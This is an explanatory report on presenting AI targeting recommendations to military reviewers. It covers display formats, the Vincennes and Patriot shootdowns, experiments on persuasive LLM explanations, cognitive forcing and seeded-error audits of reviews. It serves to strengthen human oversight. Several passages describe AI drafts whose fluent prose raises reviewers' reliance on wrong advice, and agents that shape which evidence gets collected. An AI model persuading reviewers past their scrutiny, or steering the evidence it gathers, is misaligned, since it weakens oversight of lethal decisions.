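Software can show a probability such as 50 percent as a number beside a building on a map, without a paragraph of text, and Maven's users already have displays of that kind. If fluent text can make a reviewer too sure, a command might consider relying on these older displays instead, though people have also made fatal mistakes with them.

### What each format shows and leaves out

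The same software could present the warehouse in at least four ways.

| Format | What the reviewer sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Ammunition store" beside a box on the image | How likely the label is to be right, and why |
| Score | "Ammunition store: 0.62" | The evidence behind the number |
| Map | The building, the rail yard, the nearest houses and the routes of the trucks | What the movements mean |
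| Prose | A paragraph arguing that the trucks, crates and guards point to an ammunition store | Any report or explanation the model didn't include |

A score is quick to read and easy to compare with other scores, and persuasive wording can't make it look higher than it is. But a reviewer can't see the reasoning or evidence behind it, such as whether it depends on an anonymous photograph. A score is also useful only if it is calibrated. If a model gives buildings a score of 0.62 for being ammunition stores, about 62 percent of them should actually be ammunition stores.

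A map display, such as Maven's yellow box, leaves the interpretation to the user, which can be hard for an inexperienced officer. But it lets the officer see the whole area, including a house that the written draft omits.

When a recommendation is written in prose, the reviewer starts from the model's interpretation of the evidence and has to make an effort to think of another.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

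On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combines radar tracks and other data on shared screens.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at about 13,000 feet. But shortly before the captain fired, his crew told him it was descending.

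The design of the displays probably contributed to this mistake. The captain watched large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and a short label on a flat map, but couldn't show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only in a smaller block of text on each operator's console. One operator had picked up a military identification code and attributed it to the airliner. His equipment was still pointed at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, almost 90 seconds after the airliner had taken off, so the code may have come from an aircraft on the ground there. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen. The most prominent display therefore showed the crew's mistaken identification but not the altitude, which might have made them doubt it.

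A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same information in front of him, but passed the reports on without looking at it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

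Some people did interpret the track correctly. One officer on the Vincennes called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information, so he didn't pass on his view.

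The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude alone would have been decisive. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship and ignoring warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal.

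The Naval History and Heritage Command gives a different explanation for that report. The airliner's track number had changed, and the computer had reassigned the old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about track 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 investigation found that the ships' shared data link had not confused two tracks. However, its timeline records that in the last minutes before the launch an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship's report afterwards gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it had been flying at about 380. These figures fit the later explanation fairly well. If it is right, the display was partly to blame, because the track number had been reassigned to a different aircraft without the captain noticing.

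The investigation recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe also wanted the vital information to stand out from the rest. Either change would have put a measurement next to the crew's interpretation of it. A commander receives an assistant's summary much as the captain received those spoken reports, as a finished interpretation from a source the listener has learned to trust.

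### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. The software displayed the symbol because the Tornado's descent matched its criteria and the aircraft did not answer an electronic identification signal, most likely because of a power failure on board. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on the known threat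 from Iraq.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the aircraft as friendly.

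A second Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts the two shootdowns among only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that phase of the war, or 18 percent. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but the operators' training and procedures did not cover this. Hawley attributes the crews' trust in the software to automation bias, but warns against blaming them too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do.

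The symbol also couldn't show how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a group that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator would see the same symbol for all of them. Nearly a third of the alarms would be false, even though the software was right about 99.99 percent of the friendly flights.

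On the Vincennes, the crew acted on mistaken reports from colleagues even though the system's altitude data were right. In 2003, Patriot crews accepted the software's wrong classification. A rule to trust the machine could have saved the airliner, but it helped to destroy the Tornado. A more useful rule is to show the main measurements behind an interpretation so that the user can quickly check whether they fit. The Patriot crew might have needed only one sentence: "Classified as a missile because it is descending towards you and has not identified itself, but a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder could look the same." They would have had time to read it, but given their training, they might still have fired.

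### A test of written explanations

The closest experimental comparison of a bare prediction with one explained in prose is *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. They recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether a person earned more than about $108,000 a year, and half judged whether a student would pass a secondary-school course. Each participant judged 20 people, one at a time, using a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o. The model was right in roughly 67 to 76 percent of the cases from which the researchers chose.

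A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by the same model in one of three styles. For the neutral version, the researchers simply asked the model for an explanation. For the mildly persuasive version, they asked for "a persuasive style", and for the extreme version, they asked for propaganda and logical fallacies. One extreme explanation described a woman as wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph". After each decision, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

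The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. The results did not fully match this prediction.

- **Accuracy:** It did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). If the explanations made no difference at all, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large 44 percent of the time.
- **Reliance:** People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The rise with mildly persuasive explanations was less certain, and reliance seemed to taper off with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.
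- **Confidence:** The explanations did not noticeably change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

After these planned tests, the researchers looked for an explanation in the data. These exploratory results deserve less weight, because some patterns will appear by chance if enough comparisons are made. Reliance had risen for both right and wrong predictions, and the increase for wrong ones was as large or larger. People who saw only the prediction had been better at noticing when to reject it.

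Discernment is how much more often a reviewer follows right recommendations than wrong ones. Reliance can rise while discernment falls, leaving accuracy unchanged. For example, if the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, people who follow its right recommendations 3 percentage points more often gain 2.1 correct decisions, but they lose the same number if they also follow its wrong recommendations 7 points more often.

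Two other exploratory results concern how many participants did better than the AI and how long they took.

| What participants saw | Participants who beat the AI | Time taken to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 of 80 (30.0%) | Baseline |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 (31.2%) | No clear difference |
| Mildly persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | No clear difference on average, but more variable |
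| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 (23.8%) | Much longer |

The differences in the middle column were not statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that persuasive text stops people from improving on the AI. The times understate how long prose takes to use, because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen. A reviewer under pressure would also have to count any time spent reading before then.

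The neutral style is the most relevant to a military assistant, since few commands would ask for propaganda. Even this style, with no instruction to persuade, raised reliance. But guessing a stranger's income is very different from reviewing a target. The participants weren't specialists and had no reports to open. They also learned the right answer after every case, which a targeting staff may never do. Marusich and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote explanations with broadly similar patterns of persuasive language. They doubt that newer models would change the results much, but they have not tested this on people.

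### When explanations have helped

Earlier studies mostly used simpler explanations, such as a list of the facts that counted most towards a prediction. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues of 44 studies from nine papers. According to both of Marusich's teams, the meta-analysis found no general improvement in people's decisions when they were given an explanation as well as a prediction. Explanations worked better when the material was text than when it was a table of figures. They may therefore help more in targeting, where much of the evidence is written reports, than in the tasks with incomes and grades, which used tables.

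Leichtmann and colleagues, whom Marusich and colleagues cite, also had a better result in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. It reanalysed two earlier studies in which an AI helped people judge text. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive writing, but they helped very little when it was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations gave people hardly any useful information that their own judgment didn't already supply.

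By this reasoning, an explanation of the warehouse recommendation helps if it points out something the reviewer would have missed, and does little if it repeats what the map clearly shows. The same paper suggests trying a task without explanations first to find out what people miss. A command could have officers review past cases with only a map and a score, note which facts they overlook, and have the assistant write about those facts.

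Asking users which format they prefer is a poor substitute for such a trial. In research by Martens and colleagues, also cited by Marusich and colleagues, general users found written stories more convincing than the technical explanations alone in at least 90 percent of cases. The stories also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) notes that people can find an explanation clear and trustworthy without deciding any better. Its own experiment found that adding explanations to predictions did not improve accuracy. Some researchers worked on both this study and the one with GPT-4o, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if unconnected teams had run them.

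### Showing how uncertain the software is

Showing people how uncertain a prediction is may help more than explaining it. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave 445 people similar tasks about income, credit and school grades. One group decided without help, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The third group made more accurate decisions than the second, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. In a second experiment, several ways of displaying the uncertainty worked about equally well.

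A likely reason is that the uncertainty changed from case to case, so people could use it to see which predictions to doubt. A written explanation can sound just as confident when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. But the two studies used different kinds of AI and different participants, so they don't prove that a number works better than a written explanation.

The method would also be hard to copy, because the researchers knew the right answers and used them to confirm that the uncertainty figures were reliable before showing them to anyone. They call their approach "reckless and naive" for cases where nobody knows the answer, which include almost every proposed target. They also expect poorly calibrated figures to do harm. A command would therefore have to calibrate its scores on past cases first.

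The uncertainty can appear as a number or in words. If the warehouse has a 56 percent chance of holding rockets and another building has a 79 percent chance, both are "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. Using the word alone would hide a difference that could decide which building to investigate further. Research on weather forecasts supports showing probabilities, because people make better decisions with a reliable chance of rain than with a statement that it will or won't rain. It doesn't settle whether "70 percent" works better than "likely", since both express uncertainty.

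Numbers can also mislead, because a score of 0.62 looks measured even if it rests on one informant. A sensible compromise is to write "likely (about 60 percent)" and name the weakest piece of evidence beside it. The word helps readers relate the estimate to the analysts' reports, and the number lets them compare it with other estimates.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

A command that compares formats only on accuracy could miss an increase in wrongly approved strikes. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant makes 100 strike recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. With a score, reviewers follow 90 percent of the right recommendations and 50 percent of the wrong ones, so they make 86 correct decisions and approve 5 wrong strikes. With prose, they follow 95 and 75 percent, so over many such batches they average 88 correct decisions and 7.5 wrong strikes. If they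 approved everything without looking, they would make 90 correct decisions and approve all 10 wrong strikes.

| | Score | Prose | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 81 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Wrong approvals | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Reliance | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 20 points | 0 points |

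Reviewers make more correct decisions with prose than with the score, 88 compared with 86, but they also make 50% more wrong approvals. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has the highest accuracy, because the assistant is usually right, but lets through every mistake. At the early pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, these rates would mean 17 wrong approvals a day with the score and 25 or 26 with prose.

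Accuracy counts all errors equally, although their consequences differ greatly. Wrongly rejecting a valid target may delay a strike by a day while staff gather more evidence, or it may let a rocket battery escape, whereas wrongly approving a school as a target kills children. In this example, prose leads to 4.5 fewer wrong rejections than the score but 2.5 more wrong approvals, so it is the better format only if a wrong approval is less than 1.8 times (4.5 ÷ 2.5) as bad as a wrong rejection. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad, the errors total 59 units of harm with the score (9 + 50) and 79.5 with prose (4.5 + 75).

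The conclusion reverses if the 100 recommendations are to put buildings on the no-strike list. Rejecting a correct recommendation may leave a clinic exposed, while accepting a wrong one usually means only that the force misses an opportunity to strike. At the same rates, prose would be safer because it leads reviewers to reject fewer correct recommendations.

The comparison also depends on how often the assistant is right. If only 70 of the 100 recommendations were right, reviewers would make 78 correct decisions with the score and 74 with prose, so prose would do worse on accuracy too. With these reliance rates, prose leads to more correct decisions only when the assistant is right more than five times in six. A format that did well in a trial on clear, well-documented sites could therefore do worse on harder ones.

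All these rates are invented, and a command needs to measure its own. It can show past cases with known answers to some officers with a score and to others with prose, then record how often each group follows right and wrong recommendations. The wrong ones matter most and are usually scarce. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as one group following 50 percent of wrong recommendations and the other 75 percent, each group would have to judge about 58 of them, and more if a few officers do all the judging. If the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, that would take about 580 recommendations per group, so the testers should include extra wrong ones, but not so large a share that officers start to reject everything.

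### Matching the format to the task

The evidence is too thin to rank the formats in general, but it does suggest where each is most useful.

| Task | Suitable format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a fast-moving object | A map with the label and the two or three measurements that matter most | Show what else could produce the same label |
| Deciding which of many sites to examine first | A calibrated score | Don't treat a high score as approval |
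| Finding civilians near a target | A map over a recent image | Show the date of the image |
| Working out what a building is used for | Prose with links to the reports | Include contrary reports and other explanations |
| Deciding whether to approve a strike | A map, separate estimates for the target's identity and civilian harm, and a short text | Record which statements someone has checked |
| Warning that a site may be protected | A prominent label with a short explanation | Make sure the warning reaches the person who approves the strike |

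Combining formats usually makes sense for a deliberate decision, because each can supply something the others leave out. But adding more information to a screen doesn't always help. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which relevant extra information didn't improve decisions, and Crowe complained about Aegis partly because the captain couldn't easily separate the crucial data from the rest.

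The commander might see one page about the warehouse, with a dated image of the building and every house within 500 metres. Beside the image, one line would give the chance that the building holds rockets as 25 to 50 percent, depending on whether the photograph counts as evidence, and another would estimate how many civilians a strike could hurt. A few sentences would describe the trucks, the crates of unknown size and the patrol that found the building empty.

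A page that combines prose, a score and a map is safest if the parts don't all come from the language model. If the model writes the text and the score, both may repeat the same mistake, so their agreement means little. An estimate by an analyst who hasn't read the text, or a distance that mapping software measures from the image, gives the reviewer something to compare the text with. If the text gives the distance to the nearest occupied house as 300 metres, but the map shows laundry on a line at 180 metres, somebody has to find out who lives there before the page goes to the commander.

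## Designing the review so that people think for themselves

A reviewer who has a map, a probability and a draft with links to every report can still approve the draft without comparing them. Cognitive forcing means designing the review so that people have to think for themselves before or while they see the machine's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt snap judgments. A targeting staff could do this in several ways, listed here from the start of a review to its end.

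| Design | In the warehouse case | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Committing first | The officer writes down what the building is before opening the draft | The draft can't set the officer's starting point |
| Delayed or on-request advice | The draft appears after 30 seconds, or when the officer clicks | The officer begins to form a view while waiting |
| Warnings and highlights | A notice gives the assistant's error rate, or colour marks doubtful words | The officer knows that checking is worthwhile and where to start |
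| Opposing model | Another model argues that the building isn't an ammunition store | The officer sees facts that the draft left out |
| Human devil's advocate | A colleague has the job of arguing against the strike | Someone voices doubts that others keep to themselves |
| Second reviewer without the draft | Another analyst answers the same question from the reports alone | The draft can't influence that analyst |

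### Committing first, or waiting for the advice

People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) traces the commit-first design to this effect.

Research on cognitive forcing with AI advice largely began with *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly in 75 percent of the pictures. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Under the forcing designs, people chose before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

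| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those pictures. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Forcing barely changed accuracy over all the pictures, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72 to 67 percent judging by the averages.

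In a target review, the officer could write down what the building is, how likely that is, and which new fact would change their mind. This takes longer than reading the draft, because the officer has to look at the main reports first. A command can recover some of the time by showing the officer the reports and the map while the model writes. Making the officer wait in front of a blank screen probably does little.

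*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the machine's recommendation. A draft explaining why the warehouse might hold ammunition doesn't help an officer who suspects it is an ordinary haulage depot to test that idea. The paper proposes building decision support around hypotheses instead. Staff could try this by asking the assistant to list the evidence for and against each possible use of the building, without making a recommendation.

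### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

Committing to an answer first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The questions were two hard logic problems from a law-school admission test and two estimates of how many beans or sweets were in a jar. On the logic problems, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

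One group saw the ordinary advice. For the others, the researchers added a reminder to verify it, highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the argument. The table includes only logic problems where the advice differed from the person's own answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Discernment |
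|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people follow bad advice less, but only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice (p = 0.04). The researchers tested several designs on two tasks, so a single result at that level could be due to chance. No design improved the balance on the jars. Leaving out the answer on that task cut the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85 to 57 percent, but it also cut the share who moved towards good advice from 91 to 67 percent. It also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the time they spent on the original question.

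Highlighting can do more harm than good if it leads reviewers to reject too much good advice. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. At the rates in the table, highlighting would lead them to reject about 11 more good recommendations and avoid about 4 bad ones, although the fall in following good advice was not statistically significant. That trade is worthwhile only if approving a bad recommendation is at least three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which may well be true for a strike.

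In a draft, highlighting also has the weakness that its colours reflect the model's confidence in each word, not in each fact. A model may give "truck" a low probability because "lorry" would fit as well, yet give a high probability to the name of the wrong regiment.

The wording of a warning matters too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify invented tissue samples with help from an AI that always erred in the same direction. People followed its mistakes less often if told it was wrong 20 percent of the time than if told it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the last of the three experiments, people with a warning and an AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

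A notice on a military assistant could therefore read "1 statement in 20 has no support in the cited report" instead of "95 percent accurate". The rate should come from the command's own audit. The notice should also list what the software doesn't check. Before the Minab strike, some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

### Questions about the draft

Software can also interrupt reviewers with questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article, for which GPT-4o had already written a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if a key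 step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

In the raw results, people who considered assumptions overlooked the fewest errors and people who considered changes overlooked the most. That difference was significant, but no group differed significantly from the one without questions. The order reversed in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. There, the assumptions group's odds of judging a draft accurately were less than half those of the group without questions.

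The adjusted analysis also reversed another result. In the raw figures, people were less accurate on the drafts with errors, but after adjustment they were more accurate on them. The adjusted analysis could have had its accuracy scores the wrong way round, and if so, the questions about assumptions did help. Without a correction or an explanation from the researchers, the study is weak evidence for or against the questions.

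Interviews with 12 other people suggested that the questions often prompted them to return to the source document, including some who had barely looked at it before. A reviewer who has to state what the warehouse draft assumes about the trucks may open report D and find that the trucks are only "likely" the regiment's.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. This task resembles targeting more than choosing ingredients does, because a wrong judgment can get someone hurt.

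### A model or a colleague who argues the other side

A second model can argue against every draft with little staff time. How it argues depends on its instructions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructed a model to identify the applicant a group currently favoured, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. The model was also told not to invent facts or suggest which facts mattered more. For a target ranking, the rival could be the rail bridge. The ban on suggesting which facts matter more would suit a target review less well, because the patrol's report matters far more than the number of loading bays.

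The effects on people seem modest so far. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tried a language model as devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member felt less isolated, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." That doesn't show that the group decided better, and the effect on decisions was subtle. Another junior member thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, deciding without AI would save energy. The researchers hypothesize that moderate challenge helps a group, while too much overloads people until they stop wanting the tool.

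A model that argues against a recommendation needs to search the reports itself. If it receives only the passages that the first model used, neither model can cite evidence missing from those passages, such as a patrol's report that the target warehouse was empty.

A staff can assign a colleague to argue against a draft recommendation, but everyone knows that an assigned devil's advocate would argue against any draft. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent led people to more and better solutions than role-played dissent did (*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, cited in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026). A likely reason is that colleagues have to take a sincere dissenter's reasons seriously but can treat an assigned one as playing a part. A language model told to argue against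 a draft has the same problem.

It is therefore better to find someone who really disagrees, which is easier if people record their judgments before discussing them. If five officers each write down what they think the warehouse is, the one who wrote "haulage depot" can argue for it sincerely. That officer may be the most junior in the room. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes an AI devil's advocate that presents minority views, which could let a junior analyst's doubts reach the commander anonymously.

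An objection has no effect if nobody has to answer it. The officer on the Vincennes who suspected a commercial aircraft got only a raised hand in reply. To keep objections from becoming a formality, the staff can require a written answer that cites evidence, and record whether each objection changed anything. If 100 objections in a row change nothing, the share that lead to a change is probably below about 3 percent. The drafts may be good enough to explain this, but the staff should check whether anybody still reads the objections.

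### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the draft

A second analyst could receive the question and access to the reports, but not the draft, and write a short answer. For the warehouse, they might write, "Covered trucks visit at night, but their contents are unknown. A patrol found the building empty." Someone would then compare this answer with the draft and look into every difference. This can expose something the draft left out, because the second analyst searches the reports independently.

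None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people without the AI were the most accurate group when the AI was wrong but the least accurate overall. These results suggest that the second analyst should add to the normal review rather than replace it.

If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors independently, together they catch 84 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If both read the same persuasive draft and miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. An analyst who hasn't seen the draft but has spent months with the assistant may still not be fully independent, because they may have learned to make the same kinds of mistakes. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its kind of mistake after they stopped using it.

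This design also takes the most staff time. If an independent answer takes 30 minutes, writing one for each of 340 targets a day would take 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight hours each. A command might use it only for targets near civilians and a random sample of the rest.

### The West Point experiment

Most of these experiments tested members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

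Each person saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds apiece, and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether they were friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser had supposedly either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

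Cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of trials with advice, compared with 23 percent for civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the well-tested adviser as for the other, while civilians hardly responded to the information about testing.

The paper also gives lower switching rates, which seem to contradict these. Its text puts the cadets' rates at 8.5 percent for well-tested advisers and 4.6 percent for the others, and the civilians' at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Each pair adds up to roughly the overall rate in the paper's tables (13.1 versus 14 percent for cadets, 23.1 versus 23 percent for civilians), so the lower figures look like shares of all trials with advice, although Kahn and colleagues don't say so. Each kind of adviser appeared in about half of those trials, so cadets would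 have changed their answers about 17 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 9 percent for the other kind.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in trials with AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where people could see every feature they needed, and the rates depend on that choice of trials.

| Measure | Trials counted | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | All easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
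| The same, adjusted for differences between people | Only those where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | All easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows measure the same behaviour, but one counts only the trials where the advice was wrong. That was about half of them, so its rate is roughly double the other. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Cadets had also been more accurate in the practice rounds (77 percent against 52 percent), but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

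Kahn and colleagues call the behaviour in the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. But the advice was right only about half the time, so a rate of 45 percent would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it doesn't show that cadets distrust good advice.

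The cadets' greater reliance on an assistant described as tested makes sense only if the description is true. In the experiment, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the cadets could not use the description to judge accuracy. A supplier's claim that its assistant has passed extensive tests could raise officers' reliance in the same way, so reviewers need error rates from the command's own trials.

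The comparison can't show that military training caused the difference. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and people who choose an army career may differ from other students before any training. They were also students, without the habits, good or bad, of experienced officers. The advice was a bare label such as "friendly", without a written argument. Written explanations can raise reliance, so a cadet who resists a wrong label may still accept a wrong recommendation that comes with an explanation.

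### Measuring a review with seeded errors

Staff opinion is a poor guide for choosing a design. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Bo and colleagues' participants rated all three altered versions of the advice as less helpful than the unaltered advice, including the reminder that seemed to help them most.

A command can plant known errors in drafts and count how many its reviewers catch, much as Ghosh and colleagues did with their plans.

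1. Take past drafts that someone has checked thoroughly, and copy them to a separate exercise system so that no altered draft can lead to a strike.
2. Plant one error in each of 20 drafts, and leave 40 others unaltered.
3. Mix the drafts, and give reviewers the time and tools they would have in an operation.
4. Count the errors they catch and the sound drafts they wrongly reject.

The results might look like this:

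| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong place | 5 of 5 |
| Statement with no support in the cited report | 4 of 5 |
| Lost caveat | 2 of 5 |
| Omitted contrary report | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 12 of 20 |

The reviewers caught 60 percent of the errors, but 20 errors are too few to measure the rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 39 to 78 percent. If they had caught 60 of 100, it would run from 50 to 69 percent. For omitted reports, the result was 1 of 5 and the interval runs from 4 to 62 percent, which is too wide to support a conclusion without planting more omissions.

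The sound drafts matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose the reviewers also reject 6 of the 40 sound drafts. They then approve 85 percent of the sound drafts and 40 percent of the faulty ones, so their discernment is 45 points. If a new design raised the catch rate to 80 percent but led them to reject half the sound drafts, discernment would fall to 30 points.

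Comparing two designs takes a larger test. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors under one design and 80 percent under the other, a command would need just over 80 planted errors under each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It should assign drafts to the designs at random, so that one design doesn't get the easier errors.

Reviewers who know they are in an exercise may be more careful, so the catch rate in an operation is probably lower. It can also fall over time. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day. Reviewers could also come to ignore a routine objection, or click to approve an agent's next step without thinking. A command should therefore repeat the test every few months with new errors, and an investigator examining a strike can ask for the results of the last test before it.

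## Supervising agents that task sensors and chain steps together

Reviewers can catch every false statement in an agent's draft and still miss a bias in the evidence, because the agent may have chosen which evidence to collect. An assistant that only answers questions works from reports that people gathered for their own reasons, while an agent can search those reports, request a drone, analyze the video, update the target's record and propose the next step.

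### How an early guess shapes the evidence

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes how agents could direct sensors. One agent watches a stream of data, such as vibrations or radio signals, and sends the location of anything unusual to an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates the others. The orchestrator then points a better camera or a drone there. Engineers call this cross-cueing. Agents can also predict where a vehicle is heading and turn cameras towards its route. When the network can't carry all the data, agents send more detail from the places they rate as most threatening, and drop or summarize data from the rest.

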